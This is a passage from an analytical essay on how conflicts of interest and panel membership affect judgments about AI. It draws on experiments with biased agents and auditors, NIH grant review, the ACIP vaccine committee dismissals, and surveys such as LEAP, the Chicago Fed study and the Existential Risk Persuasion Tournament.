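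The agents' private valuations still favored their clients, averaging $17.6 million for sellers' agents and $9.8 million for buyers' agents. Part of the gap may have come from anchoring, since agents had already seen their client's own valuation, but the gap remained significant after Moore and colleagues adjusted for that. The agents also greatly underestimated how much their roles had affected them. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million, which together account for about an eighth of the gap.

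Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some got a fixed $9, some got a share of their client's gains, and some could earn up to $10 if their client chose to reward them with future business. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private valuations. Agents with a fixed fee were biased too, so a role can bias people even when they gain nothing financially from the bias. Pay may still matter, because the sums were tiny and, with 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

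A third experiment kept the pay fixed and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some agents never met their clients, some sat next to them but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers' agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and the closeness of the relationship made no significant difference. The agents were also overconfident. When offered a bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57 percent accepted, but only 25 percent of the valuations were that close.

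These experiments support the second premise. A tie can change people's judgment even when they are trying to be honest and stand to gain by being accurate. An engineer who has spent months defending her company's model in public may therefore sincerely overrate its safety when a panel asks for her private opinion. Telling her to be impartial probably wouldn't help much, because she wouldn't know how far to correct.

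The experiments also have some bearing on the third premise, since both groups of agents missed the professors' figure of $14 million, itself a panel's judgment, in the direction that suited their clients. But the errors nearly cancelled out. The midpoint between the two groups was $13.7 million in the second experiment and $13.9 million in the third. A panel with equal numbers of opposed partisans might therefore do quite well on average if their biases are about the same size, but the biases would not cancel out on a panel with ties on only one side.

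### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers could measure actual pollution, which gave them a better standard of comparison than a panel's judgment.

Gujarat has required yearly audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Normally, the plant chooses an audit firm and pays it. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state regulator. There were safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of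 about 24,000 rupees per audit, much less than it would cost to take and analyse all the samples, so presumably many auditors were not taking them.

The sample was all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report concluded.
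- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the "back-checks".
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges make back-checks at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the legal limit for particulates in chimney gases, but in the back-checks 59 percent were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that were low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29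 percent of their readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The same auditors therefore gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them and whether anyone might check their work, so the drop was not due to more honest firms joining.

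The plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders. It issued closure warnings or cut off the power in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where the reading was over ten times the limit. An accurate audit was therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the new system's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

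This is the clearest support for the third premise. The auditors' errors favoured the clients who paid them, and most of the errors disappeared when the arrangement changed. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

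The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, which some people now propose for AI evaluators, and how much came from the back-checks. The rewards for accuracy may have had a separate effect, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when those rewards began. Random assignment alone might have achieved little, because auditors who expected no checks could still have skipped the measurements or taken bribes.

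The Gujarat experiment is also a poor argument for excluding people, because many of the same firms did the audits under different incentives. The problem there was mostly fabricated data rather than sincere bias. Back-checks can catch fabrication because someone can measure the chimney again, but nobody can check a forecast about 2040 that way.

### Bias and expertise in grant review

The fourth premise concerns what a panel loses by excluding people. Li (2017) studied this in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, which looked at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score grant applications. A reviewer may give high scores to work close to her own because she favours her field, or because she recognises good ideas that outsiders would miss. Li needed a way to tell these two causes apart.

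Li used whether a reviewer had cited an applicant's research as a sign that the two worked in related areas. But better scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. To separate the two, she used the difference between permanent committee members, who serve for several years and have more influence, and temporary ones. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by two reviewers, both permanent members for the first applicant and both temporary for the second. The first applicant has more influential reviewers in related areas, but the applicants should be about equally good. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* confirms that the distributions of quality were statistically similar.

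Li then compared the committees' decisions with the quality of the applications, which she judged by citations to the research that followed, including research from applicants whom the NIH had turned down. The logic is easiest to see as a straight line:

score = *a* + *b* × quality

If a committee favours applicants close to its permanent members, it gives them higher scores at the same quality, which raises *a*. If those members are better informed, the committee's scores follow quality more closely, which raises *b*. For example, a committee with no permanent member close to the applicants might give a weak application 50 points and a strong one 60. If a permanent member were close to both applicants, the committee might give them 55 and 75. Both applicants have benefited from favouritism, but the gap between their scores has doubled, so the committee is also better at telling good work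 from bad.

Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), said that the benefits "tend to dominate", which sounds a little more confident. Either way, seeking out impartial reviewers could make funding decisions worse.

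There are good reasons not to apply Li's result directly to people with financial ties, such as salaries or shares. It is better evidence about intellectual conflicts, because the reviewers were close to the applicants' subject and the NIH already keeps reviewers away from applications by their closest colleagues. Excluding reviewers because they are close to a field necessarily removes their expertise too, whereas shareholders can sell their shares and keep their expertise. Employees are somewhere in between, because some of what they know comes from access that only the job gives them.

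Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If scientists in a field tend to cite their friends as well as fund them, some favouritism will look like good judgment. The study also covers only submitted applications, so it misses anyone whom the bias deterred from applying. Li herself told Love, in the interview *When the Experts Are Biased*, that researchers who expect the NIH to be biased against their field may put less work into their research and applications. She told the American Economic Association that a field that looks like an "old boys club" might deter students from minorities or rural universities from entering it.

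Whether exclusion pays off also depends on the size of the panel. Suppose that insiders' estimates of some risk are 4 percentage points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points around that. Outsiders have no bias, but they know less and their estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Averaging over a bigger panel shrinks the random scatter but does nothing about a bias that everyone shares. For a panel of *n* people whose random errors are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the average is the square root of

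bias² + scatter² / *n*

In a made-up example, a single insider has a typical error of 6.4 points and a single outsider 15. A panel of ten insiders has a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ten outsiders. With 25 people, the error is 4.1 points for insiders and 3.0 for outsiders. Outsiders become more accurate at about 13 people. In general, excluding insiders makes more sense for a survey of hundreds than for a committee of eight. Large groups of outsiders lose their advantage if they all get their information from the same few articles, because their errors are then no longer independent.

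Organisers could also exclude only the people with the most worrying ties. Pham-Kanter made this case to Relias Media, a medical publisher, warning that with a simple tally of financial ties "we will lose some good along with the bad". Her results suggest starting with people who sit on the advisory board of the company under review.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., fired all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get each approved vaccine and when. He said the committee was full of conflicts of interest, according to The Sun's *Vaccine panel conflicts at historic low when Kennedy fired members*.

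Kennedy had told the Senate that 97 percent of ACIP members had conflicts. Think Global Health's *Transparency Misinterpreted* traced the figure to a 2009 audit of disclosure forms that members of all the CDC's advisory bodies had submitted in 2007. On this account, the 97 percent refers to omissions on the forms, which are not the same as conflicts. The forms were also 18 years old by the time of the dismissals.

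Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, reviewed the disclosures for 99 ACIP voting meetings between 2000 and 2024, counting ties both to the maker of the vaccine under discussion and to its competitors. Lurie and Kanter had also led the two studies of FDA votes, so they were unlikely to dismiss conflicts. The average share of voting members who reported a conflict fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024. Research funding was the most common type. From 2016 on, less than 1 percent of members had conflicts involving personal income, such as consulting fees or shares.

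The true rate of current conflicts may have been even lower, because the CDC's data included past relationships. USC Schaeffer Center's *Conflicts of Interest on CDC Vaccine Panel Were at Historic Lows* adds that members may have listed ties that the government doesn't count as conflicts, such as industry support for research on insurance coverage. But the study relied on what members chose to report and covered only financial ties, so it would have missed a member whose career depended on defending a particular vaccine. It also didn't examine how members voted, so the few with conflicts may still have been biased.

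Still, it is hard to justify the dismissals with the four premises. From 2016 to 2024, an average of 6.2 percent of ACIP's voting members reported a conflict at each meeting. With between 13 and 14 people voting, that is fewer than one person per meeting. ACIP already expected members to withdraw from discussions and votes on any product for which they had a current conflict. Even if every reported tie had distorted a vote, Kennedy could have removed the bias by excluding one or two people and kept everyone else's expertise.

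The dismissals also changed the range of opinions on the committee. Kennedy chose the new members, and according to the USC Schaeffer Center some of them had been critical of vaccines. A member who has publicly attacked vaccines has the same kind of intellectual stake as one who has spent a career promoting them. The whole membership changed at once, so different advice from the new committee could be a composition effect and would not show that the old committee had been biased.

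In March 2026, a federal district court issued an injunction pausing Kennedy's overhaul of ACIP and of vaccine policy, and by May the government was appealing, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026). Techdirt reported that the court ruled this way because Kennedy had not followed administrative procedure law in forming the new committee or in changing the childhood vaccination schedule. The CDC had revised that schedule in January to resemble Denmark's, and Techdirt saw no sign that the new ACIP had asked for the change.

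The injunction may not survive. By early October 2026 the appeal had reached the First Circuit, where the judges seemed puzzled by parts of the order and one said he couldn't tell what authority it rested on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported in August that Kennedy has been recruiting for a separate body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which last met in 2024. Because the dispute over ACIP is about procedure, the courts could settle it without deciding whether the dismissed members' ties had affected their advice.

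## Whether employer and profession predict AI forecasts

Moore and colleagues randomly assigned roles in their experiments, but nobody can randomly assign AI researchers to employers. Researchers can instead ask people in different jobs the same questions about AI and compare the answers. This can show whether people's ties correlate with their forecasts, but not whether the ties cause the difference. In the two most detailed comparisons so far, profession and employer were surprisingly weak predictors of people's forecasts.

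### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the first three surveys. The 339 experts who completed at least one survey were 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions.

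The organisers looked for people whom policymakers would likely consult, such as highly cited scientists, contributors to leading AI models and staff at well-known think tanks. They grouped people by current employer, so a computer scientist who had moved from a university to an AI company counted as industry. Each question came with written rules for deciding the answer later. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, so panelists who skew a forecast to make their employer look good reduce their chance of winning one.

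Murphy and colleagues compared four groups of experts on 68 forecasts about how fast AI will improve, spread or affect society. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. The difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level in 32 of them (7.8 percent), which the researchers called similar to what chance would produce.

Of the 408 comparisons between groups, 32 were statistically significant. If the groups did not differ at all, about 5 percent of the comparisons, or 20.4, would be significant by chance. If the comparisons were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √(408 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 4.4. The actual count would then be 2.6 standard deviations above 20.4, and a count that high would occur by chance roughly once in 100 tries.

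But the comparisons are not independent. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, because panelists often gave several figures for each of several dates. If the economists on the panel are pessimistic about self-driving cars in 2027, they will probably be pessimistic about 2030 too. Chance differences therefore come in clusters, which makes high counts more common than they would be if the comparisons were independent. For example, if the comparisons came in blocks of six, with the same result throughout each block, the standard deviation would be about 10.8, and 32 would be only 1.1 standard deviations above the expected number.

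The groups are also small, as Murphy and colleagues point out, so any single comparison could easily miss a real difference. With about 70 people in each group, a true gap of 0.3 standard deviations would be significant only about 43 percent of the time. If all 408 comparisons had gaps that large, about 170 would be significant. With gaps of 0.1 standard deviations, about 37 would be, which is much closer to the actual 32. The typical difference between professions is therefore probably small, although differences on a few questions could still be large.

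The experts disagreed with each other, but not along professional lines. One question asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 81 percent or more. One expert described a scenario of rapid AI progress as "unhinged", while another thought there was wide consensus that AI was evolving rapidly.

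Experts differed more clearly from superforecasters and the public. Superforecasters predicted significantly less progress than experts on 26 percent of the forecasts and more on 4 percent. For example, the median superforecaster expected autonomous vehicles to provide 8 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert expected 20 percent. The public predicted less progress than experts on 71 percent of the forecasts. Some of that contrast comes from the large public sample, which makes even small differences statistically significant. A randomly chosen expert would expect more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public only about 58 percent of the time.

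### The Chicago Fed study

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups about the future of the US economy: economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the working paper in March 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

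Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3 percent) completed the survey. After they removed people who didn't fit their criteria, 69 economists, 27 industry staff and 25 policy researchers remained. They also had answers from 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Such a low response rate leaves a lot of room for non-response bias. The economists who took part were younger, less experienced, more often male and more often European than those on the invitation list. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers to correct for experience and continent. This slightly lowered the forecasts of economic growth and had a bigger effect on forecasts of the size of the labour force. They did not reweight the other groups, which were smaller, so those results describe only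 the people who answered.

For most results, the paper combines industry staff and policy researchers into one group of "AI experts". It therefore mainly compares economists with AI specialists, and gives little information about whether working for an AI company matters.

Participants made forecasts both unconditionally and for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent. Every group's median unconditional forecast of economic growth for 2025 to 2029 was 2.4 or 2.5 percent a year.

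In Karger and colleagues' study, the forecasts of economists and AI experts diverged when both groups had to assume rapid AI progress and look ahead to 2050. The table gives each group's median forecasts.

| Forecast for around 2050, assuming rapid AI progress | Economists | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic growth per year | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Growth in labour productivity per year | 4.0% | 5.0% |
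| Unemployment rate | 6% | 8% |
| Adults in the labour force | 55% | 54% |
| Workers' share of economic output | 45% | 40% |
| Real median household income | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 80% | 80% |

The AI experts expected the economy to grow by 5.3 percent a year, which would double it in about 13 years. The economists expected 3.5 percent, which would double it in about 20. Superforecasters (4.0 percent) and the public (4.5 percent) were in between. Although the AI experts expected more growth than the economists did, they expected less of it to reach workers.

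Profession may well explain some of this gap. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies take a long time to spread, and they often cited electricity, cars and personal computers. Someone who builds AI models is less likely to base a forecast on the history of electrification. Still, the two groups' ranges overlap a lot. The typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth would be between 1.0 and 7.0 percent, while the typical AI expert gave the same chance to a range of 2.3 to 9.3 percent.

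Karger and colleagues report as a key finding that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them. The forecasts seem to support this, but the paper's statistical analysis doesn't test it directly. The analysis separates each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement among forecasters, one group at a time, so it cannot measure how much the groups differ.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much profession explains forecasters' disagreement. The median unconditional forecast of growth for 2045 to 2049 was 2.5 percent among economists and 3.0 percent among AI experts. If these were the averages of two equally large groups, and AI experts disagreed with each other as much as economists do, the variance between the groups would be (0.5 / 2)², or about 0.06, and the variance within each group would be about 0.92. Profession would then explain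 about 6 percent of the disagreement. It would probably explain more in the rapid scenario, where the gap between the groups is 1.8 points rather than 0.5.

The analysis also suggests that economists disagree much more about how AI will affect the economy than about how capable it will become. For growth up to 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent of the total variance, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was individual forecasters' own uncertainty. If this is right, inside knowledge of unreleased models would do little to settle the economists' dispute. However, some of them may have interpreted the same scenario differently, which would exaggerate the difference between the two figures.

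The two studies support each other less than they seem to. They share several authors and a funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), and they recruited industry staff in similar ways. If AI company employees with unusual views tend to ignore invitations to take part, both studies would have missed them.

### Company leaders and Anthropic's staff

The people who run AI companies have predicted much faster progress than the typical LEAP expert. Murphy and colleagues collected some of their public statements. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI was almost certain that AI would be more intelligent than all humans combined by 2030. The average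 LEAP expert gave only a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, and a 28 percent chance to one in which AI stays close to its 2025 level.

The comparison is loose because the leaders were not answering LEAP's questions. Murphy and colleagues summarise them as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. That summary doesn't fit Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in August 2025 that AGI was perhaps five to ten years away, or between 2030 and 2035. Leaders also speak in front of investors, recruits and regulators, and nobody pays them for accuracy. People who expected AI to change the world soon were presumably more likely to start an AI company.

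In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026, 91 percent of its employees who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mostly about the future.

The 52-point gap isn't good evidence of an employer effect, because Anthropic's employees also differ from the average American in education, age and knowledge of AI. LEAP's experts also expected more progress than the public did. A better test would be to ask AI researchers at universities the same question. If 85 percent of them gave the same answer as Anthropic's staff, expertise would explain most of the gap. If only 50 percent did, the employer would look more important, although inside knowledge could still be the reason.

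### Why surveys could miss an employer effect

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Suppose those 20 expected faster progress than everyone else by half a standard deviation, and the other 56 had the same views as the rest of the panel. The industry average would then be only 0.13 standard deviations higher. About one in eight comparisons between industry and another group would be statistically significant, as would around 35 of all 408 comparisons. The actual number was 32, so LEAP's results are compatible with a large effect at these leading companies.

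Industry staff were also less likely to take part. On Murphy and colleagues' expanded recruitment lists, 57 of 1,640 industry professionals joined, or 3.5 percent, compared with 8 to 11 percent in each of the other professions. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of the people invited but 8 percent of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave these employees extra weight, raising their share to 16 percent, and the overall results barely changed. But this weighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like those who didn't. It also doesn't affect the 408 comparisons between professions, which used unweighted data.

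Critics often suspect members of the effective altruism movement of tilting AI panels. People with ties to the movement made up 14 percent of those invited and 28 percent of those who answered. A similar adjustment that reduced their weight made no meaningful difference to the results. However, the definition of these ties was very broad and covered anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, so it may have grouped committed members with people who only work on the same subject.

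Even a clear gap between the forecasts of company staff and academics could come from self-selection or inside knowledge instead of the employer's influence. Finding no gap would not rule out that influence either, because opposing effects could cancel out. Company staff may see more of their models' failures than outsiders do, which would lower their forecasts, while loyalty or share options could raise them. LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it could eventually compare panelists' forecasts before and after they change jobs. That would be better evidence, although some people change jobs because they have already changed their minds.

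An employee's financial interests can also encourage high forecasts of capability and low forecasts of harm. Someone with shares in an AI company gains if customers and investors believe its models are very capable, and may lose if governments believe they are dangerous. The effect on forecasts of harm is less certain, because a warning about danger can also make a product sound powerful.

LEAP's comparison of professions uses 14 questions on topics such as test scores, investment, electricity use and the overall impact of AI on society. None of them is about how likely AI is to cause a disaster. The results therefore don't show whether company staff understate danger, the bias that would most worry a government choosing people to judge whether a model is safe to release.

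### Forecasts that all the groups got wrong

Experts from different professions can agree on a forecast that turns out to be wrong. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 20 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040. The middle half of the experts' forecasts for 2030 ranged from 10 to 50 percent.

On 8 September 2026, ten months after Murphy and colleagues published these forecasts, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a computer had checked the proof in the programming language Lean. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, with Anthropic's model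 Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof with several proof-checking programs.

One question provides limited evidence about a panel. Events that deserve a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five, so the experts may have been reasonable but unlucky. Suppose you initially thought 20 percent and 60 percent were equally likely to have been the right forecast in 2025. The outcome is three times as likely under the 60 percent forecast, so you would now be 75 percent confident in that forecast. The early date makes the panel look worse, because if the experts had spread their 20 percent evenly over the period to the end of 2030, they would have given only about a 4 percent chance to a solution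 by September 2026.

The result favours an individual expert who said 50 percent over one who said 10 percent by five to one, but it is weak evidence about which profession forecasts best, because profession explained little of the disagreement.

The second proof surprised even people who knew about the first. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The two surprises shouldn't count as fully independent evidence, since both reflect the same rapid improvement in AI's mathematical ability.

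The reasons LEAP's experts gave for their forecasts involve a conflict of interest. The most common reason for a high forecast was Hassabis's claim in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier-Stokes, and would do so within a year or a year and a half. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention this claim, and a few dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

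Hassabis had an obvious commercial interest in making his company's AI sound impressive, and the institute's president did not. Yet Hassabis was much closer to the truth. A rival company produced the solution about 20 months after his claim, only slightly later than he had predicted. Experts who ignored him because of his job would have made their forecasts worse.

One accurate prediction doesn't make company leaders reliable forecasters. Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. A LEAP panelist said Anthropic's chief executive had predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in the US within six months, and called the prediction "a fantastic dud".

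LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late 2025 survey in which experts predicted the best AI score on a set of hard coding problems. Their median forecast was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader commented that this was only five of 15 problems, and that the score might have been rather different on another set. But in earlier research, the institute had also found that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older tests. Adding more professions to a panel won't correct an error they all share.

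By spring 2026 the panel had become somewhat more bullish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports LEAP's eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which respondents forecast when most LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

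The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80 percent and expected it in 2047. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't would move the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s, because they gave 2065 as the year by which AGI would be 75 percent likely if it arrived before 2100.

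The same survey asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time, counted in hours of human expert work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR reported 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before the survey closed. Experts expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of the usual pattern in 2025.

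The institute also repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale up to 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between them by about half. Since these averages cover the same people, they changed because people changed their minds, not because of a composition effect.

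## How the mix of members moves a panel's estimate

LEAP's organisers could rule out a composition effect on that question because they compared answers from the same people. Most surveys draw new respondents each time, so their results can change even if nobody changes their mind.

### What happens to the mean and the median

Suppose a panel contains two groups, such as academics and company staff. The panel's mean is a weighted sum of the two group means:

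panel mean = *w*₁ × *m*₁ + *w*₂ × *m*₂

Here *m* is a group's average answer and *w* is its share of the panel, so the shares add up to 1. Each additional group adds one term. A composition effect occurs when the shares change but the group averages don't. With two groups, if group 2's share rises, the mean changes by that rise times the gap between the group averages, *m*₂ − *m*₁.

The table shows results for a panel of 100 people who estimate the chance of an AI disaster. Each person answers either 1 percent or 10 percent.

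| Members who say 1% | Members who say 10% | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 40 | 4.6% | 1% |
| 51 | 49 | 5.41% | 1% |
| 49 | 51 | 5.59% | 10% |
| 45 | 55 | 5.95% | 10% |

Between the top row and the bottom row, the organisers replace 15 of the 100 members. This raises the mean by 0.15 × 9, or 1.35 percentage points, but makes the median ten times as high. The median changes only when the people who say 10 percent become the majority, which takes just two replacements between the middle two rows.

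The median jumps because nobody's answer lies between 1 and 10 percent. If the answers were spread evenly over that range, the median would move gradually too. The median therefore protects well against one extreme member, but it can be very sensitive to membership when a panel has split into two camps.

The median and the mean also each leave out information about the panel. If 60 members answer 1 percent and 40 answer 10 percent, the median is 1 percent, which doesn't show that a large minority think the disaster is ten times as likely. The mean is 4.6 percent, which nobody on the panel believes, and a reader might take it for the view of a moderately worried group. The mean also barely reflects how low the low answers are. If the 60 members said 0.001 percent instead of 1 percent, it would only fall from 4.6 to 4.0 percent.

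### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. It asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes.

The institute found the superforecasters with the help of Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company that tracks top performers. It found the experts by advertising and by contacting academic departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). A call for applicants on a forum for effective altruists, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered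 $2,000 to $10,000 and included an endorsement from Will MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Many people in the movement worry about AI, so this difference is a likely source of a composition effect, although going to one meetup doesn't make someone a committed member.

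Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and submitted new forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). A "catastrophe" kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

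| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

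The way the institute recruited experts might explain part of the gap. Suppose that experts who had attended one of the movement's meetups put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent on average, and other experts put it at 2 percent. If attendees made up 42 percent of the experts, the experts' mean would be about 5.4 percent. If they made up 9 percent, as among the superforecasters, it would be about 2.7 percent. The 10 and 2 percent estimates are invented, but they illustrate how recruitment alone could double a panel's estimate. Such a difference between attendees and other experts wouldn't show that the movement made anyone worried, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to go to its meetups.

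In a post on the tournament's biological risk questions, Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that several recruitment channels were close to effective altruism or directly concerned with existential risk. They therefore expected their biological experts to be more worried than, say, people who attend the Global Health Security Conference.

Dropouts changed the mix further. According to a comment under the 2023 announcement, 51 percent of experts and 19 percent of superforecasters dropped out. The commenter suspected that experts who agree to debate the end of the world for months, and then finish, are unusually open to unorthodox ideas. That is plausible, but nobody measured the participants' personalities. There is a better check for the biological questions. Only seven of the 14 biological experts answered the final survey, but Bridget Williams and the institute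 found that their main conclusions about how the answers had changed still held when they counted only people who completed both surveys.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by being persuasive. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. This isn't conclusive, because someone could sincerely believe that AI will be fairly safe until it becomes much more capable.

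The most worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run. Someone who mostly talks to other worried people may misjudge how common their view is, which is a composition effect on a smaller scale.

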